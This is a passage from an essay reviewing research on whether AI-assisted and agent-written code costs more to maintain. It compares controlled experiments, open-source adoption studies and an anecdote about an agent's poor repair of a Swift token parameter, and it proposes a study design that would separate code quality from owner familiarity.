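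Some requirements, such as a clear page layout, are also hard to state in logic. The rule about juniors can be stated exactly, but an agent could state it wrongly and then prove that the app follows the wrong rule. The secretary probably couldn't read the logic to catch the mistake, but she could still answer a question about a particular case, such as whether a junior who opens the app at breakfast should be able to book a court for nine that night.

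## Does code that its owners do not understand cost more to maintain?

Tests, AI reviews and proofs assess a program in its current form. The tennis club will keep changing its app for years, as most software owners do. This work, called maintenance, includes fixing faults, adding features and adapting to changes in outside software. Naur expected maintenance to go badly once nobody understood the program.

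### Worse code or less familiar people

Suppose the club hires a programmer to allow two-hour bookings, and the job takes a whole day. The agent may have written the one-hour limit into nine different files, so anyone would have needed a day. In that case the code is worse than it should be, and somebody could tidy it. Or the limit may be in one sensible place, and the programmer spent most of the day finding it. Then the code is fine, but the club needs someone who knows it.

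To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to compare four groups making the same change. The hours in this example are invented:

| | People who were there when the code was written | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten code | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| Agent-written code | 7 hours | 8 hours |

Here the owners of agent-written code need three hours more than the owners of handwritten code. Newcomers, who know neither codebase, need one hour more for the agent's code, so that hour must come from the code itself. The other two hours come from the owners' familiarity with their code. Owners who wrote their code are three hours faster than newcomers (4 hours instead of 7), but owners who directed an agent are only one hour faster (7 instead of 8).

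A study that compares only newcomers can detect the one hour but not the other two. A study of whole projects combines all three hours with any extra work that comes from having more code.

### A controlled test of the code itself

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, compared how developers extended unfamiliar code that others had written with or without AI. The experiment ran in two phases between October 2024 and January 2025. In the first, developers added a feature to a small Java web app for finding recipes, and the researchers collected 39 working versions made with AI and 37 made without it. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI. Of the 151 people who finished a task in either phase, 95% were professional developers.

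Most of the AI users worked with the assistants GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor (a code editor with AI built in). One participant let a tool do most of the work, but the researchers saw nobody hand the entire task to an agent. The results are therefore about code that a developer had supervised closely.

| Second-phase result | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
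| CodeHealth score, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Share of lines that the tests run | 70% | 70% |
| How productive developers felt, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

Chance could explain all of these differences. Time is the best measure of real cost because owners pay for it. CodeHealth takes off points for more than 25 patterns that make code hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. Borg's employer, CodeScene, makes CodeHealth, and his earlier research links it to maintenance costs and defects. The share of lines that tests run is a weaker guide, because a test can run a line without checking that it works correctly.

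The experiment found no penalty for AI-assisted code, but it couldn't rule one out. Its range for the difference in median time is from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and 38 minutes would be about a fifth of the other group's time. The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

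Two thirds of the developers assigned to the second phase never submitted a working solution. If tangled code had made people give up, the completion times would not show it, because they cover only those who finished. But there is little sign that this happened. The researchers invited about three developers for each first-phase version, and 40 people finished with AI-assisted code, compared with 35 with code written without AI assistance.

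Some submissions were much larger than the averages suggest. In the first phase, four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, and one added 10,788, while nobody without AI added more than 660. Most of the 10,788 lines were comments, tests and an outside library. The two largest submissions also had the highest CodeHealth scores, because CodeHealth averages over files and does not measure how much code must be maintained.

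Nobody in the second phase had seen the code before, so the experiment tests whether the code itself was worse. It can't show whether the first-phase developers would have struggled to return to their own work. The students who built a game with an agent did about as well as the others when they extended it, but they started with a more complete game.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Borg and colleagues chose which features people would add, but in real projects, people who can produce code faster may add much more of it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of adopting it. It uses a difference-in-differences design, like the study of the company that set out to double its output. Cursor gained an agent in November 2024 and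 made it the default three months later, so the results combine the effects of an assistant and an early agent.

| Measure | Average change after adoption | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | Yes |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Probably not |
| Warnings | +30.3% | Very unlikely |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | Yes |
| Complexity | +41.6% | Very unlikely |

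The gain in speed lasted about two months. In the first month, commits rose by 55% and projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. Warnings and complexity stayed high after the burst of activity ended. The 25% rise in complexity reported in the paper's discussion doesn't match its results.

The warnings come from SonarQube, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. Some are false alarms, and others would take seconds to fix. The complexity score goes up with each branch or loop, and by more when one is inside another. The warning count and the complexity score are totals for the whole codebase, so they can rise even if every new file is as good as the old ones.

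In a second analysis that accounted for the growth of the codebase, adopting Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. The extra warnings therefore seem to come mostly from having more code. The 9% increase in complexity is better evidence that the code itself was harder to follow.

The researchers also estimated how complexity affects later speed. They report that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines it adds the next month by 64.5%. Their coefficient, −0.718, gives a smaller fall:

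```
2^(-0.718) = 0.61, a fall of 39%
2^(+0.718) = 1.645, which is probably where 64.5% came from
```

By the same formula, the 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%. The model's estimate of the boost from Cursor is 184%, so complexity would have to reach about four times its old level to cancel it. He and colleagues accept that complexity and warnings alone probably can't explain why the boost disappeared. They suggest that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. In months when developers still edited Cursor's settings files, their projects kept some of the extra speed, although people may also edit settings more when they are busy.

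The slowdown could come from the complexity of the code or from developers' limited understanding of it. Developers on projects with more complex code may also have read less of it, but the scans measure only the code, and the researchers had no record of what anyone knew. Lines added are also a poor measure of progress, because a developer who tidies a codebase may add very few.

### Problems that stay and code that goes

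In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems after they entered a codebase. They collected 302,579 commits that named an AI tool, from 6,299 GitHub projects, and scanned the files before and after each commit. They counted a problem as introduced by AI if it appeared only after the commit, on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the problem was still in the latest version of the project.

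About 9% of the commits introduced problems, and those commits introduced 17 or 18 each on average. Most of the problems (89.3%) were "code smells", patterns that work but make code harder to maintain, such as an unused variable. Another 6.0% could make the program fail, and 4.7% were security risks. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 86% of the reported problems in it were real.

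Of the tracked problems, 22.7% were still in the latest version. The share was about the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). Perhaps developers remove most problems within weeks and leave the rest, although the older commits also came from older tools.

How long a problem stays in the code is only loosely related to its maintenance cost. An unused variable can stay for years and do almost no harm. In the Firecrawl project, an AI commit used a variable that didn't exist, so the program failed whenever it reached that line, and the fix came 42 days later. In another project, Stirling-PDF, the maintainers removed a harmless unused variable the next day. A problem also counts as gone if somebody deleted the whole file.

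Liu and colleagues didn't compare AI commits with human ones because they couldn't be sure which commits contained no AI-written code. Earlier research found that code smells in human-written code can also last a long time. The study therefore shows that AI-written code creates later maintenance work, but does not show that it creates more than human-written code does.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Symbols are named pieces of code, such as functions. Agents' symbols changed more often after they were introduced (7.33% compared with 4.10% for people's), and developers or agents removed them sooner, after a median of three days instead of 34.

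This could mean that the agents' code was bad, or that agents routinely replace their own code, which may cost very little. Liu and colleagues count what stays in the codebase against AI, whereas this study counts what is removed. Neither is a cost in itself. A better measure would be how long someone spent on each change and whether a fault had made it necessary.

### Who does the extra work

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) looked at people's work more directly. It compared Microsoft's open-source projects in the programming languages that Copilot officially supported with those in other languages, before and after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. Copilot then mainly suggested code as people typed, which is very different from what today's agents do.

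Occasional contributors became more active, and the least active of them made 43.5% more commits. The projects' core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Pull requests needed 2.4% more rework (changes between submission and merging).

Reviews and rework take up people's time, but the researchers counted them without measuring hours. The increase in rework is small and happened before the code was merged, so some of it may come from accepting more beginners' work rather than from maintaining it later. The researchers inferred Copilot use from a project's programming language, so they couldn't tell who had used it. Their counts also don't separate bad code from code that was new to the reviewer.

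Still, the person who saves time with AI may not be the one who does the extra work. Revert rates stayed fairly flat at the company that set out to double its output, but they would not include this extra work. If a core developer spends an afternoon repairing a pull request before merging it, there may be nothing to revert.

### A repair that worked and made the code worse

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes in detail how code can get worse. Doernenburg's Mac app, CCMenu, shows whether a team's latest automatic builds have succeeded. It could already get this information from GitHub, and he wanted to add support for GitLab, a rival service. He tried this in the summer with Windsurf, an AI code editor, running Claude Sonnet 3.5, and again more recently with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5.

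He asked the agent to write GitLab versions of three existing GitHub files. Some of the functions in those files take a token, a kind of password that gives access to private projects. Public projects don't need one. In Swift, the app's programming language, `String` means a piece of text that must be there, and `String?` means one that may be missing. The agent made the token compulsory, roughly like this:

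```
func projects(group: String, token: String)
```

Nothing went wrong until the next step, when new code called the function with a token that might be missing. The compiler refused to accept this. Doernenburg pasted the error message back to Windsurf, much as Karpathy had described doing, and Windsurf changed the call:

```
projects(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")
```

The added part means "if there is no token, use an empty piece of text". The code compiled and mostly worked, but the app now had two ways to represent a missing token, and every other call to the function would need the same workaround. A programmer who later checked for a missing token could easily overlook the empty ones. The right repair was to add a question mark in the function itself, so that it read `token: String?`.

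The agent also proposed a cache (a store of saved results) that the app didn't need, and couldn't explain why it had proposed one. It wrote complicated code for a problem that exists on GitHub but not on GitLab. It rebuilt web addresses in several places instead of using the existing functions, and often left out an option that the app needs for testing.

These are faults in the code, so they would slow down anyone who worked on it later. But Doernenburg could prevent them because he knew why the token was optional and which functions already existed. The secretary would have accepted the empty text because the app worked. The two causes can therefore make each other worse, since owners who don't understand their code accept poor repairs, which make the code worse and harder to understand. This fits Naur's claim that only people with a theory of the program can tell a sound extension from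 a patch. It also suggests that what Storey calls cognitive debt can turn into technical debt.

Borg and colleagues could easily have missed this in their experiment, because developers supervised the AI and the code changed only twice. Doernenburg, however, calls his account an anecdote and chose which faults to describe. He found that Claude Code with the newer model produced better code and needed less correction, and he now uses it regularly.

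### Leaving maintenance to the agents

People who think it is enough to check the code's behaviour can reply that agents will do the maintenance. The owners then wouldn't need to understand the code, and it wouldn't need to be pleasant to read.

An agent has to relearn the code in each session, but this may take only minutes and cost a few dollars. If so, people's lack of familiarity would matter much less. The quality of the code would still matter, because the agent would have to find all nine places that contain the one-hour limit. Doernenburg thinks that agents, like people, find complicated code harder to work with.

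The figures from Liu and colleagues offer some support for this reply. The AI commits removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a small net reduction. However, they introduced more faults that could make a program fail than they removed, and about one and a half times as many security problems as they removed. The totals include problems in code that people had written, so they don't show how well agents maintain their own work.

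In one of these projects, Copilot had written a command in a form that could let an attacker run their own commands if the program ever passed it outside input. A later commit, also made with Copilot's help, removed the risk. AI can make this kind of fix, but a person or another program has to notice that it is needed.

Agents may also break things that used to work, as all three systems did when Vir and colleagues changed a rule in their scheduling app. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of breaking any given rule that no test covers. After 50 changes, each such rule has a 61% chance of still working (0.99 to the power of 50), so in an app with 20 of them, about eight would be broken. In an experiment with only one change, 99% of the rules would still work.

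None of the main studies in this section follows an agent through a long series of changes to its own program. An experiment could give an agent 30 successive requests for the same app and run all the earlier tests after each one. If failures became more common, the cause could be the state of the code or harder requests. It would help to distinguish these causes if a second copy of the agent received the last 15 requests but started from a well-maintained version of the same app.

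Agents could also replace bad code instead of maintaining it, but a rewrite based on the secretary's messages might lose any rule that exists only in the code.

### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because they measure different things:

| Study | The AI | Who worked on the code afterwards | What the results can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Assistants | Newcomers, without AI | Worse code, if the effect is large |
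| He and colleagues | Cursor, before and after it gained an agent | Each project's contributors | More code and more complex code, and a slowdown from any cause |
| Liu and colleagues | Assistants and agents | Each project's contributors and their AI tools | Problems in the code, but not whether people's code has fewer |
| *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* | Agents | Not specified | How soon code changes, but not why |
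| Xu and colleagues | An early version of Copilot | Core developers | Extra work from any cause |

The amount of code probably explains much of the difference between the first two studies. Borg and colleagues asked everyone for the same feature, and the code made with AI was about as easy to extend as the rest. The projects that adopted Cursor could add as much code as they liked. If each new file is about as good as the old ones but there are many more files, we should expect both results. There could also be a small difference in quality in both studies, because an effect as small as the 9% rise in complexity would probably not show up in an experiment with 75 people.

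Supervision may matter too. An experienced developer who works with an AI assistant can reject a bad suggestion before it enters the codebase. A developer who leaves an agent to work alone has to find the problem later, and the secretary probably won't find it at all.

None of these studies compares people who wrote their code by hand with people who had an agent write it, when both return to it months later. So they don't measure the time that unfamiliarity adds to maintenance (two hours in the invented example), although this is the problem that most worries Naur and Storey.

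### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could recruit, say, 40 small teams and give them the same list of features to build over a year. Half the teams, chosen at random, would have agents write the code, and the rest would write it themselves. After three, six and twelve months, the researchers would make the same new requests for every codebase. The team that built the codebase would carry them out on one copy, and a team that had never seen it would carry them out on another. This would fill all four cells of the table at the start of this section.

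The researchers should record the hours people spend, the agent fees, and any faults that reach users. They should allow agents for only some of the requests, since a team might need to understand its code only when it works without agents. Because every team would build the same features, extra code would affect the results only if it slowed someone down or caused a fault.

Such a study would be expensive, and the agents would be out of date by the end of the year. It might also be hard to find developers willing to write code by hand for that long. A large company could run a cheaper version by having its teams swap a few randomly chosen maintenance tasks each month. This would show how much knowing the code helps, and whether it helps less when an agent wrote the code. But the teams would have chosen how much to use agents, so the company couldn't be sure that the agents caused any difference.

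The comparison would have to differ slightly for people who can't program. The secretary and someone from another club could each ask the same agent to add two-hour bookings to a copy of her app. If she took at least as long as the stranger to get a working result, and her version broke as many of the club's rules, then directing the agent the first time had taught her very little that helps with maintenance.
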